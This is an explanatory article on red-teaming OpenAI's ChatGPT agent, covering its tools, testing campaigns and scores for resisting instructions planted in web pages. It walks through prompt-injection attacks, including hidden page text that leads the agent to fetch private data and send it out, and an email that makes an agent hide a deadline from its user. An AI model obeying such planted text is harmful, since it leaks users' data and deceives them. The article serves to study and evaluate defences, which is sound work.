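# Red-teaming of OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, July 2025

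## What was ChatGPT agent?

ChatGPT agent was a mode of ChatGPT, the US company OpenAI's chatbot, that carried out tasks on its own computer instead of only answering in text. OpenAI released it on 17 July 2025 and withdrew it about a year later. A subscriber could ask it to book a trip, rearrange meetings or update a spreadsheet. To do this, it could open websites, run code and, with the subscriber's permission, read their email and files. AI developers use the word "agent" for systems that choose each step towards a goal a person has set.

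ChatGPT agent was the first release that let users ask ChatGPT itself to take actions on the web. OpenAI acknowledged in its launch post, *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), that the wider set of tools and larger number of users raised the overall risk, even with new safeguards. Two concerns shaped the testing: strangers could plant instructions in web pages the agent read, and the underlying model might know enough biology to help someone do serious harm.

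### The tools

The model behind the product belonged to the same family as o3, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). OpenAI had released o3 three months earlier as a reasoning model, meaning one that works through a problem at length before it answers. Around the new model OpenAI put five means of reaching information and acting on it:

- A visual browser, which gave the model screenshots of web pages as a person would see them and let it click, scroll and type.
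- A text browser, which served for simpler searches and for reading large amounts of text quickly.
- A terminal, that is, a command line where the model could run code, analyse data and build slides or spreadsheets. Its access to the network was limited.
- Direct access to APIs, the interfaces through which one program requests data from another without going through a web page.
- Connectors, which are links that let ChatGPT read a user's account with another service, such as Gmail, Google Drive or the code-hosting site GitHub.

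All of these tools worked on one remote virtual computer that OpenAI hosted. The computer kept its state as the agent moved between tools, so the agent could download a file in a browser, process it with a terminal command and open the result in the visual browser. A task usually took between five and thirty minutes, according to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* as of June 2026.

Users could watch a running commentary, interrupt with new instructions, pause the work, or stop it and keep the partial results. *ChatGPT Agent*, an entry in the AI Agent Index, a catalogue hosted at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, put the product between levels 2 and 4 on a scale of autonomy. This range ran from passing control back and forth with the user to asking for guidance and, in some cases, going ahead without a reply. The entry also records that the agent attached a cryptographic signature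 to every request it sent to websites, so that site owners could tell its visits from those of people.

### Operator and deep research

OpenAI already sold most of these abilities separately. Operator, released in January 2025, was an agent that used a cloud browser to fill in forms and place orders, as VentureBeat's *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT agent that gives ChatGPT its own computer* describes. It could scroll, click and type on a live site, but it was poor at long analysis and could not write a detailed report. Deep research searched the web over many steps and wrote up its findings at length, but it could not operate a website to narrow down its results or access anything behind a login.

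OpenAI said it combined Operator and deep research because it had seen that many Operator requests were research questions better suited to deep research. Users whose tasks needed both products had to divide the work between them. The merged agent could research a question, act on a site and return to the research within one conversation.

OpenAI's own figures showed that the merger improved performance. On BrowseComp, OpenAI's own test of finding hard-to-locate facts online, the agent scored 68.9%, 17.4 percentage points above deep research. It also beat the o3-based model behind Operator on WebArena, a set of realistic tasks on websites. On an internal test of professional work, such as preparing a competitive analysis of urgent-care providers, expert judges rated its output as equal to or better than that of skilled people in about half the cases. The agent was weaker at spreadsheets.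 It completed 45.5% of the tasks on SpreadsheetBench when it could edit the files directly, compared with 20.0% for Microsoft's Copilot in Excel and 71.3% for people. These gaps are large enough to be meaningful even though OpenAI did not run the benchmark on the same software as its creators.

### One task, step by step

The requests OpenAI suggested at launch included a briefing on upcoming client meetings, based on the user's calendar and recent news, and a slide deck about three competitors. Combined, they make an ordinary office task, such as finding out which clients the user is meeting this week, looking up what those companies have been doing, and turning the findings into slides.

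The agent would start with the calendar, which it could read through a connector without opening a web page. Once it had the clients' names, it would use the text browser to read news stories and company announcements. It would switch to the visual browser for any information behind menus and filters that work only on a graphical page. If a trade journal required a login, the agent would pause and ask the user to take over. In takeover mode, the user operates the agent's browser directly, and the model does not see what the user types, including passwords. When the user hands the browser back, the agent continues on the site with the user's access.

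To make the slides, the agent would write and run code in the terminal, check the result on its virtual screen and deliver a file that the user could edit. OpenAI called this feature a beta and warned that the formatting could look rudimentary. If the user then wanted to email the deck to a colleague, they would have to log the agent into the mail site through the browser, because connectors could only read. OpenAI had trained the agent to ask for permission before it sent anything. This request is called a user confirmation, and the agent was meant to make one before any action with consequences.

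By the end of such a job, one session has included private calendar entries, text written by strangers, and a live login to the user's email. Neither predecessor combined all three. According to the system card, a successful attack could do more damage than before because the agent had access to more tools at once.

### Terms used in the testing

OpenAI published a system card for ChatGPT agent on the day of release. A system card is a developer's public report on a system's tests, risks and safeguards. Some of the card's results come from automated tests with fixed sets of questions, and others from red teaming, in which people try to make a system fail or cause harm so that the developer can fix the faults. OpenAI assigned human red teamers to two areas, prompt injection and biological risk.

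In a prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in content the agent reads, such as a web page, to divert it from the user's task. OpenAI's help page gives the example of a user who wants a restaurant for a group dinner and lets the agent look at a calendar and recent emails. One site the agent visits contains a malicious comment with instructions to fetch a password reset code from the user's Gmail and send it to another website. The user may not notice. Sending private data to someone who should not have it is called data exfiltration. An injection can also make the agent take an action the user didn't want or give a wrong answer.

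In a jailbreak, by contrast, the attacker is the user, who words a prompt to get material that the model is meant to refuse. The developer has to protect other people from the user, and can suspend the user's account. When the attack is an injection, the developer has to protect the user from an outsider who has no account to suspend, and the model has to distinguish what its user wants from text that merely looks like an instruction. The system card does not always follow this distinction. One of its tests is called "prompt injection hijacking", although the hostile text comes in the user's own message.

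When a model refuses to answer a dangerous question, testers can't tell whether it could have answered. For its capability tests, OpenAI therefore also trained a helpful-only model, a version that doesn't refuse and is never released to the public. The company still treats the scores as a lower bound, since better prompting or further training might reveal more capability.

OpenAI uses those capability tests in its Preparedness Framework, a policy for tracking abilities that could cause severe harm and setting the safeguards they require. A model reaches the framework's High threshold for biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI applied the High safeguards to ChatGPT agent from the first day as a precaution, though it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold.

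### Launch, decline and withdrawal

OpenAI released the agent to Pro subscribers on the first day and to Plus and Team subscribers over the following days. Pro subscribers could send 400 messages a month and the others 40, with the option of buying more through credits. Under the rules on a later help page, only requests that started a task counted toward the limit, and replies to the agent's questions did not. Enterprise and Edu plans got access on 8 August 2025, according to OpenAI's release notes, *ChatGPT agent* (2025). The agent was not available at first in the European Economic Area and Switzerland, and users of the free plan still had no access in June 2026. OpenAI kept the separate Operator site open for a few more weeks after launch and then shut it.

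In January 2026 The Decoder's *ChatGPT Agent reportedly lost 75% of its users*, citing The Information, reported that the agent's weekly paying users fell from four million right after launch to fewer than one million within months. The peak was about 11% of the 35 million subscribers at the time. Some people could not work out what the agent was for, and others did not know it existed. Slowness, unreliability and security problems also discouraged use. The figures come from the press, not OpenAI, but they fit the company's shift at that time towards narrower agents, such as one that only researches products for shoppers.

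OpenAI brought back a general agent on 9 July 2026 under the name ChatGPT Work, which it announced in *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026). Work ran on the newer GPT-5.6 and could spend hours on a project, working across a user's apps and files. The announcement did not mention ChatGPT agent, but Geo News' *OpenAI unveils AI agent to complete work tasks across apps* (2026) traced Work's development from Operator and deep research through ChatGPT agent. Unlike ChatGPT agent, Work could at first use its cloud browser only on public sites that required neither a login nor a payment, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. On 25 August, OpenAI began letting Plus and Pro subscribers sign in to websites through the browser.

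There is no official date for the end of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* cover the summer and autumn of 2026 almost day by day and give a shutdown date for the Atlas browser, but no entry from late June to the end of October announces the agent's removal. The help page still listed the agent as available on 6 June. By 15 July, paying users were complaining in a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Agent mode menu disappeared after recent performance issues (Plus plan)*, that they could no longer start it. One had noticed that the link to its product page now led to ChatGPT Work.

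The thread also suggests that access did not end for everyone at once. Bradleycooper, the subscriber who opened it, at first lost only the menu entry and could restore it by narrowing the browser window. A forum representative replied that the agent's availability was under investigation. Later posters found that no workaround helped. One had been without the agent for more than a month, while another had used it the day before.

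By 5 September 2026, OpenAI's help page, *ChatGPT agent*, opened with a notice that the agent was no longer available and directed readers to ChatGPT Work. OpenAI had last edited the page 22 days earlier, so the notice was up by about 14 August. OpenAI therefore withdrew the agent between early June and mid-August, and many subscribers had already lost it by 15 July, within a week of Work's launch.

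## How did testing change when the tools were merged?

OpenAI had tested deep research and Operator as separate products, and each had limits that made some attacks hard. Deep research read many pages written by strangers, but it had few ways to send anything out. According to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), it could not visit or construct arbitrary web addresses, and its code tool had no internet access. Operator could act on websites, but it did everything through one browser.

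For the merged agent, OpenAI kept its standard tests of chat answers, added tests of what the agent did with its tools, and brought in outside testers to attack it.

### How an attack uses several tools

A month before the launch, Willison (2025) described the general problem in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", argued that an attacker can easily steal a user's data when an agent has access to private data, reads text the attacker could have written, and can communicate externally. A language model receives its user's request and the contents of a web page as one run of text, so it cannot reliably decide which instructions to follow based on where they came from.

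OpenAI gave an example in its launch post that fits this description. Instructions in an invisible part of a web page could trick the agent into sharing private data from a connector with the attacker. In the case of a user who wants a briefing on upcoming client meetings, the attack would go like this:

1. The agent reads the user's calendar and email through connectors. The names, dates and messages become part of the text the model is working from.
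2. The agent opens a page about one of the clients. The page looks normal to a person, but its code contains an instruction to the agent.
3. The model mistakes the instruction for part of its task and passes the data on. It might type the data into a form, send a message from an account the user has logged in to, or open a web address that contains the data.

The connector, text browser and terminal could each pass a separate test even if an attacker could use them together to steal data. A test of the connector alone would show that it could read data but not send it. A test of the text browser with no private data in the session would show that a hostile page could spoil an answer but had nothing to steal. The terminal might look safe because it could only fetch files, but a fetch request can carry data out in its address. OpenAI had blocked this route in deep research, where an attacker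 might have used it to steal an API key, a password that programs use.

The number of paths also grows faster than the number of tools. Suppose hostile text can arrive in three ways, private data can come from three places, and data can leave in three ways. Testing each of these separately would take nine tests, but they combine into 27 paths.

The danger predated the merger, since Operator could already meet all three of Willison's conditions once a user had logged it in to an email account. Willison listed it among the products that such attacks had affected by February 2025. The merger added sources of private data and ways to send it. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* includes a real attack on ChatGPT from 2025, in which planted text posed as a company procedure and asked for an employee's details to be sent to an outside address. In testing, the attack worked half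 the time when the user asked ChatGPT to check every source it could find about a new-employee process, a request that suited the attacker.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published three weeks after the agent's launch, describes a safeguard for sessions that combine connectors with the browser. Once ChatGPT had called a connector, its browser could open only stored copies of web pages, so it could not send live requests while private data was in the session. Testing the browser alone would never trigger this rule, because it applied only after a connector call.

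### What the chat-style tests could not detect

Much of the agent's system card covers tests that OpenAI had developed for chatbots. To test for disallowed content, OpenAI asks the model for things such as hateful material or criminal advice, and another model grades whether the answer breaks OpenAI's policies. ChatGPT agent scored between 0.988 and 1.000 on the standard set, where 1.000 means no unsafe answers. OpenAI acknowledged that this set is no longer a useful measure because recent models do so well on it. On a harder set of longer, more realistic conversations, the agent scored between 0.803 and 0.989 and beat o3 in all 11 categories.

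OpenAI also used StrongReject, an academic test set for jailbreaks. The company inserted known jailbreaks into requests the model should refuse and graded the answers the same way. The agent scored between 0.987 and 0.996 across four categories, about the same as o3.

Another group of tests put the user's requests in conflict with the system message, which contains the developer's standing instructions. In one, the system message forbade the model to write "access granted" unless the user met a secret condition, and the user tried to make the model write it anyway. In others, the user tried to extract a password or the system message itself. OpenAI reported that the agent performed about as well as o3.

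These results help in judging whether a user can get the model to write something harmful. They are of little use for judging whether a web page can make the agent do something harmful, because the hostile text always comes from the user and the graders read only the model's answer. If an agent forwarded a private email to a stranger and then wrote an accurate summary of the day's news, a grader who saw only the summary would mark it safe.

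The tests of conflicting instructions have a similar gap. *Large-Scale RL Improves Instruction Hierarchy on Frontier LLMs*, a 2026 paper, summarises a ranking that Wallace and colleagues proposed in 2024, in which the system message outranks the user's message and both outrank tool output. OpenAI's tests covered conflicts between the system message and the user. Instructions planted on a web page arrive in tool output, so a model could pass all of these tests and still follow a planted instruction. The abilities do overlap, since in the 2026 paper, training a model on conflicts between instructions also made it better at ignoring injected commands.

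Later figures from OpenAI suggest a large difference. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model, failed on about 0.05% of attacks delivered directly in chat and, on average, 3.77% of attacks delivered through content the agent processed. The two tests used different attacks, so the exact ratio means little, but a good score in chat doesn't carry over to tool use.

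### Tests of what the agent did

Deep research already had prompt injection tests, but they mostly measured changes to the final answer. The attacks tried to make the model write "hacked", advertise a website or add an irrelevant translation. After OpenAI's safety training, two of 1,166 attempts succeeded. A theft that left the answer unchanged would not have counted as a successful attack. In a passage that Willison quoted, OpenAI said Operator's model had recognised all but one injection in an early internal red-teaming session. Without the number of attempts, it is hard to estimate how often an attack would work.

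OpenAI published four scored tests of how ChatGPT agent handled planted instructions. Two measured whether the agent ignored irrelevant instructions, one in the text browser and one in the visual browser. The other two measured whether it resisted attempts to steal data. In one, the sensitive information was already in the conversation, while in the other the agent would have to fetch it before sending it out. The agent scored lowest on this last test, which is the closest of the four to the combined attack.

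OpenAI also tested the agent for ordinary mistakes and its responses to harmful requests. It measured how often the agent asked for confirmation before an action such as a purchase, and it manually ran eight tasks in which the agent might carelessly share private data. It also tested whether the agent refused requests to gamble, transfer money or invade someone's privacy.

The money-transfer test shows why OpenAI needed to measure actions. ChatGPT agent matched or beat o3 on the chat-style tests, but those tests did not reveal that it had become worse at refusing to move a user's money. It refused high-stakes financial tasks in 89% of cases, compared with 98% for Operator running on o3 and 92% for Operator's earlier model.

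The new tests still didn't cover the whole product. None of the four descriptions mentions a connector or the terminal, and three of the tests concern only the visual browser. OpenAI noted that the scores measured the model's behaviour without the monitors and other safeguards around it. The full system may therefore have been safer against known attacks than the scores suggest, but the tests didn't measure whether an attacker could get past the model and all its safeguards together.

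OpenAI filled part of this gap for GPT-5. It added a test in which hostile text arrived through tools such as connectors, and two outside groups spent two weeks attacking ChatGPT's connectors and safeguards as a system. They reported 47 findings, 10 of them notable.

There was also no published test of whether the agent might cause harm of its own accord. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, an independent review of the system card, noted that OpenAI had tested earlier models for scheming (secretly pursuing goals their developers did not intend), but apparently had not tested ChatGPT agent for it.

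### When the answers are on the web

Web access caused a different problem for tests of the model's capabilities. Many of these tests use questions whose answers are online. If the agent finds the answers, it gets a high score without showing that it could work them out itself. OpenAI calls this contamination.

Testing the agent without its browser may underestimate the risk, because a person trying to misuse it would have the browser too, and finding scattered information is one way the agent could help them. But if the browser is on, the agent may copy an answer from the web and testers may mistake that for skill. OpenAI handled this tradeoff differently from test to test.

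For cybersecurity, OpenAI used more than 100 public "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Because people publish solutions to such challenges, OpenAI focused on results from runs without browsing. It also reran o3 and o4-mini on the same updated set to compare the models fairly.

OpenAI left browsing on in several biology tests and tried to remove copied answers. For ProtocolQA, which asks the model to find the error in a laboratory procedure, OpenAI blocked certain websites, used a classifier to flag possible cheating and had people review every flagged attempt, according to its GPT-5 system card.

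OpenAI had earlier reported that a helpful-only version of o3 with browsing scored 43%, slightly above the 42% median of the 19 PhD scientists who took the test. Part of o3's score came from looking up answers. After further cleaning, its score fell, and every model OpenAI compared scored below the median scientist.

Another option was to use unpublished questions. OpenAI and Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote a private set on practical laboratory knowledge. Browsing improved the scores somewhat on this set too. Because the answers were not online, this is better evidence that web access really helped.

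When OpenAI tested the agent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions across many subjects, it blocked websites where it had seen models cheat. It also used another model to read everything the agent's tools returned. If the agent found a page whose main purpose was to give the exact answer, the attempt counted as wrong, but a textbook or paper that happened to contain the answer was acceptable. This rule may have made the agent's 41.6% score slightly too low, because the agent might have solved some of the rejected questions without the page.

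Browsing can also lower a score unfairly. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the agent got 91.4% right and o3 with browsing got 95.4%. When OpenAI checked the results by hand, it found cases where the agent's more thorough research exposed possible errors in the answer key.

### Who tested the agent

The table below covers the campaigns in which people tested the agent or its safeguards by hand. Two of the testers were government bodies: CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States, and UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute. A universal jailbreak is a single method that works across many forbidden requests. The reasoning monitor is a second model that screens biology-related content to determine whether the user may see it.

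| Testers | People | Time | Version | Access | What they looked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several cybersecurity organisations, names undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Prompt injections that steal data |
| OpenAI's internal red team | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Prompt injections that steal data |
| Signature Science, a life-sciences security organisation | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Model before safeguards | Undisclosed | Help with designing new biological threats |
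| SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation | 8 members of its AI group; 2 virologists did the red teaming | About 10 hours of red teaming; the rest undisclosed | Helpful-only | ChatGPT platform | Dangerous biological abilities and willingness to help |
| Invited biosafety and biosecurity experts | 7 | 3–5 hours each | Helpful-only | Tasks with and without tools | Biological abilities and help for users of different skill |
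| OpenAI's Red Teaming Network | 16, all with biosafety-relevant PhDs | Undisclosed | Pre-release, with early safeguards | Web interface | Universal jailbreaks in biology |
| FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation | Undisclosed | 40 hours over two weeks | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Ways past the biological safeguards |
| Novices, after a trial with experienced red teamers | 33–48 per quiz and condition; total undisclosed | At least a day of practice, then two 60-minute quizzes | Pre-release | Web interface in one quiz, no AI model in the other | Whether the agent helps people without biology training |
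| UK AISI | Undisclosed | Four rounds, starting in May 2025; hours undisclosed | o3 with earlier safeguards, then agent prototypes | Monitor's reasoning, internal policies, helpful-only models; account bans switched off | Universal jailbreaks in biology |
| CAISI, before release | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Prototypes | Biology queries supplied by OpenAI | Weaknesses in the biological safeguards |
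| CAISI, after release | Undisclosed | July 2025; hours undisclosed | Released product | Early access had let the team study the system's design | Security flaws in the agent |

The government entries draw on both the system card and OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). CAISI's later work led to an attack that combined ordinary software flaws with agent hijacking.

Eight of the eleven campaigns concerned biology. OpenAI gave no headcount for the other three, which concerned prompt injection or the agent's security, and it did not name the outside firms that tested prompt injection before release. It said it was withholding details of the attacks to avoid helping future attackers. This is a good reason to keep the methods secret, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI left out the number of testers or the hours they spent. For GPT-5, OpenAI published the length of the campaign and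 the number of findings without revealing the attacks.

The campaigns are also hard to compare because they tested different versions. Testers used the helpful-only model to measure abilities and a pre-release product to measure the safeguards. The version may even have changed during a single campaign. During SecureBio's work, the agent appeared to switch from long chains of searches and code to short answers after about 15 seconds of reasoning, and its scores on the affected tests fell below o3's.

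OpenAI later cited more than 5,000 hours of safeguard testing in its account of the government work, but that figure isn't specific to ChatGPT agent. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI gave the same figure for its GPT-5 campaigns, which involved more than 400 outside testers.

The day after launch, VentureBeat added further confusion by merging three testing campaigns into one. It reported that OpenAI had given 16 "PhD security researchers" 40 hours to test the agent, and that the red team had found seven universal exploits. The 16 people had PhDs relevant to biosafety and belonged to OpenAI's Red Teaming Network. FAR.AI did the 40 hours of testing. UK AISI found the seven exploits over four rounds of testing, with access to internal information that ordinary attackers would not have.

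The same article attributed the three figures correctly further down, but it also counted prompt injections among the Red Teaming Network's 110 submissions, all of which came from a biological campaign. The seven attacks were ways for a user to get past the biological safeguards, but a reader could easily conclude that security specialists had found seven ways for a malicious website to take over the agent. OpenAI has not published how many prompt injection attacks its unnamed cybersecurity testers found.

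## How well did the agent resist instructions planted in web pages?

OpenAI published four scores for how well ChatGPT agent resisted planted instructions, ranging from 67% to 99.5%. The agent scored highest against artificial examples in its text browser and lowest when hostile pages contained instructions to fetch private data and send it away. In both data-theft tests, it scored below Operator running on o3, one of the products it replaced.

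### What counted as a pass

In each test, the agent found instructions on a web page that did not come from its user. It passed a case if it ignored them, and the score is the percentage of cases it passed. For three of the tests, OpenAI also reported scores for Operator, both with o3 and with its earlier model, GPT-4o.

| Test | ChatGPT agent | Operator on o3 | Operator on GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
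| Irrelevant instructions, text browser | 99.5% | No score | No score |
| Irrelevant instructions, visual browser | 95% | 89% | 82% |
| Theft of data already in the conversation, visual browser | 78% | 80% | 75% |
| Theft of data the agent must first fetch, visual browser | 67% | 75% | 58% |

OpenAI tested the text browser on hostile pages that it generated artificially instead of taking them from testers' attacks. Despite the test's name, some of these pages contained instructions to steal data, which the agent also had to ignore. For the visual browser, OpenAI built a similar test from scenarios that came up during red teaming.

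The two theft tests covered only attempts to obtain the user's data. Sometimes the data was already in the conversation. A user might have given the agent a home address for a delivery, and a hostile page might then contain an instruction to type that address into the attacker's form. The agent passed if it did not follow the instruction.

In the test with the lowest scores, the agent would first have to get the data from somewhere else, as in the help page's example, where it fetches a password reset code from Gmail. OpenAI did not explain how it scored an agent that opened the mailbox but stopped before sending anything. A strict rule would count that as a failure even though no data had left the account.

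All three systems did worse when they had to fetch the data, even though an attack with more steps should give the agent more chances to notice that something is wrong. The attacks in that set may have been better written, but OpenAI published no examples that would show whether they were.

### The comparison with Operator

ChatGPT agent did better than the GPT-4o version of Operator in all three shared tests. Its results against the o3 version were mixed. The agent followed irrelevant instructions in 5% of cases, compared with 11% for the o3 Operator. But attacks succeeded more often against the agent when the data was already in the conversation (22% compared with 20%) and when it had to fetch the data (33% compared with 25%).

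OpenAI did not comment on the decline. It also did not publish the number of cases in each test, so some of the difference may be due to chance. If each model was tested on a separate random sample, the gap between 67% and 75% would need about 250 cases per model to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level, and the gap between 78% and 80% would need about 3,200. Fewer cases could be enough if OpenAI gave every model the same ones.

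The 2-point difference is best treated as a tie, but the 8-point difference may well be a real decline. Even if it is not, the new model showed no improvement over Operator at protecting data, although it failed less than half as often on irrelevant instructions.

Data theft may be harder to resist because typing a user's details into websites is part of the agent's normal work. An instruction to enter an address in a form looks much like a step in a booking, so it may be harder to spot than an instruction to praise a shop during a question about tax. This would explain why every system did worse on theft than on irrelevant instructions, but not why the newer agent did worse than o3.

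The 99.5% score on synthetic pages deserves the least weight, because artificial examples can easily repeat familiar patterns, whereas people trying to break a system keep going until they find something unusual. The agent failed ten times as often on the red-team scenarios. The browser may explain part of the difference, because OpenAI changed both the browser and the source of the examples between the two tests.

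### Why the scores are not real-world attack rates

OpenAI tested the model without its other safeguards, so an attack that succeeded in these tests might still have failed against a user. An automated monitor, a request for confirmation or a limit on network access could have stopped it.

The scores also don't measure how often users met an attack. Every test case contained one, and OpenAI drew the cases from a "challenge set" and red-team scenarios, not from ordinary browsing. OpenAI's system card contains no estimate of how many web pages carry attacks, so the rate used here is invented. Suppose that one page in 100,000 carried an attack as effective as those in the hardest test, and that the agent read 30 pages per task. It would meet an attack in about one task in 3,300 and follow it in about one in 10,000, before any other safeguard acted. Few users would ever notice a problem, but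 if four million people, the agent's reported peak, each started one task a week, the agent would still follow an attack about 400 times a week.

In another respect, the scores may overstate the agent's resistance, because a real attacker can adapt to the model and a fixed set of attacks can't. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, shows how much this can matter. CAISI tested an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It used AgentDojo, a public set of simulated workplaces, banks and travel services containing hostile text meant to divert the agent. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time.

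CAISI then worked with red teamers from UK AISI to write attacks specifically for this model. They developed the attacks on some of the office tasks and tested them on others they had held back. The success rate rose to 81%, and the new attacks also worked in the other simulated settings.

OpenAI's red-team scenarios were probably a harder test than AgentDojo's standard attacks. However, OpenAI did not say which model the testers were attacking when they found the scenarios. If it was Operator or an early version of the agent, OpenAI could have trained the final model against similar attacks before measuring its score.

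### An attacker who can try again

A failure rate of one in three is high for a single attempt, and the risk grows with repeated attempts. If each attack succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 33%, an attacker would have a 55% chance of success after two attempts, 70% after three, 86% after five and 98% after ten. Even the agent's 95% score on irrelevant instructions would leave a 40% chance of at least one failure in ten attempts.

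Independence means the result of one attempt does not change the odds of the next. This is unlikely to hold exactly. At one extreme, a third of the attacks in OpenAI's test might have worked every time and the rest never. Repeating a failed attack would then achieve nothing, and the chance of success would stay at 33%.

Models vary from one run to the next, so the effect of repeating an attack lies between these extremes. CAISI measured it by running attacks for five harmful tasks 25 times each. The average success rate rose from 57% on a single attempt to 80% over all 25, whereas applying the formula to the 57% average would have predicted success almost every time. Some tasks remained hard to force on the agent even with repeated attempts.

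A real attacker can also reword the instructions after each failure. They could buy a subscription, test the instructions on their own account and plant them only once they worked.

An attacker who doesn't care which user falls victim can target many users' agents. If 1,000 agents each encountered one attack as effective as those in the hardest test, about 330 would follow it on average, whether or not the outcomes were independent. Other safeguards would then have to keep those users' data from reaching the attacker.

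### Secrecy and outside checking

OpenAI's concern that published attacks would help future attackers is reasonable, because a planted instruction is text that anyone can copy and try on other products. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, took successful attacks from a public competition and reran them on many models. The 44 attacks that had worked on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. One template worked in 21 of the competition's 41 scenarios with only small changes in wording.

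Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether OpenAI's cases were hard, whether its graders judged them correctly or whether it later fixed the weaknesses. Nor can they run the same cases on a competitor's agent. AgentDojo, by contrast, was public, so when CAISI's staff began using it, they were able to fix several bugs in its standard scenarios and add missing risks, such as the theft of all a user's cloud files.

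The competition's organisers published the software and scenarios but kept most of the attack texts private. They released 95 attacks on Qwen, a model whose weights are public, after checking that none of them worked on any closed model. Each participating developer received the attacks on its own models, and UK AISI and CAISI received the complete set.

OpenAI could have shared the cases behind its four scores with a trusted outside group in the same way. It could also have published the number of cases, the margins of error and the exact scoring rules without revealing any of the attacks.

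### Resistance in 2026

The competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe is also the broadest public measure of how well later models resist planted instructions. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran it with advice from CAISI and UK AISI and support from several developers, including OpenAI. Over three weeks, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The scenarios covered agents that use software tools, write code or operate a screen.

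In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. In one scenario, a user asks for a summary of urgent emails. A fake marketing email contains instructions to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the agent complies, the user misses the deadline because nothing in the summary shows that a message was left out.

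Dziemian and colleagues report that participants successfully attacked every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios included in the final results. The number of successful attacks rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so participants were not running out of attacks that worked.

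The competition counted every failed attempt, while OpenAI's set favoured difficult attacks, so these much lower rates are not directly comparable with ChatGPT agent's 33%. When the organisers reran only attacks that had already worked on at least one model, the success rate rose about fivefold for both models, from 8.5% to 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.5% to 2.5% against Opus 4.5.

The competition's artificial conditions also helped the attackers, who could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. The organisers had also asked developers to switch off their filters. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their attack success rates as an upper bound for attacks with a single chance to succeed, not as an estimate of how often attacks on users succeed.

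More capable models were not reliably more resistant. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, a Chinese model, scored about the same on a test of advanced science, but attacks succeeded nearly twice as often against Gemini. The developers' training methods seemed to matter more than capability.

OpenAI has since changed its training substantially. *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that learned by playing against other models. It earned rewards for successful attacks, while the defending models earned rewards for resisting and finishing their original task. GPT-Red found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios copied from the competition, compared with 13% for human testers. The announcement doesn't give the number of attempts on each side, but the gap suggests that the people who tested ChatGPT agent in 2025 may have missed many attacks that a stronger automated tester would have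 found.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder pointed out that Sol still failed against about 3.8% of attacks through outside content, so many would succeed over hundreds or thousands of attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, released in September 2026, resisted 99.79% of such attacks, so its failure rate was about one-eighteenth of Sol's.

OpenAI used the same approach to train Astra and to generate this test, which may have improved Astra's score. Gray Swan's more independent evaluation used 1,810 attacks from its 2026 competitions to estimate the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed in a given scenario. The estimate was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol. Astra is clearly more resistant than Sol, but an attacker who can keep trying still has a realistic chance of succeeding. OpenAI did not include the four tests from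 July 2025 in Astra's prompt injection results, so Astra can't be compared directly with ChatGPT agent.

The newest figures are for dots, always-on agents that OpenAI launched on 29 September 2026. They run on Astra and handle email and other connected apps without waiting for each request. In 100 simulated runs, OpenAI sent them 50,000 emails, 16,600 of which contained attacks, and recorded no successful attacks. Another 2,638 attempts, in which GPT-Red revised its emails after each failure, also failed.

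This is much stronger evidence than OpenAI published for ChatGPT agent, partly because it includes the number of attempts. But attacks within one run share a setting and an attacker, so they are not fully independent. If each of the 100 runs counts as one trial, the result is still consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 3% per run.

Human testers also found weaknesses in how the agent handled sensitive information and asked for confirmation, which the automated tests had missed. OpenAI changed the confirmation rules, which fixed the problems in the scenarios it retested. It launched the product while still working on known vulnerabilities, arguing that most attacks needed a lot of preparation and either very permissive user instructions or advanced techniques.

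Gray Swan held further rounds of its competition up to August 2026, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a model from the AI company Reflection. Reflection and other developers are sponsoring a three-week public contest with large prizes for planted-instruction attacks on production agents. The contest targets both the models and the software around them.

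## How was the agent's access to users' accounts and data limited?

OpenAI backed up the model's own resistance to planted instructions by restricting what the agent could read, send out and do without its user. An attacker who fooled the model would then have less data to steal and fewer ways to get it out. Software enforced some of these limits whatever the model did, while others depended on the model asking for permission or on the user paying attention.

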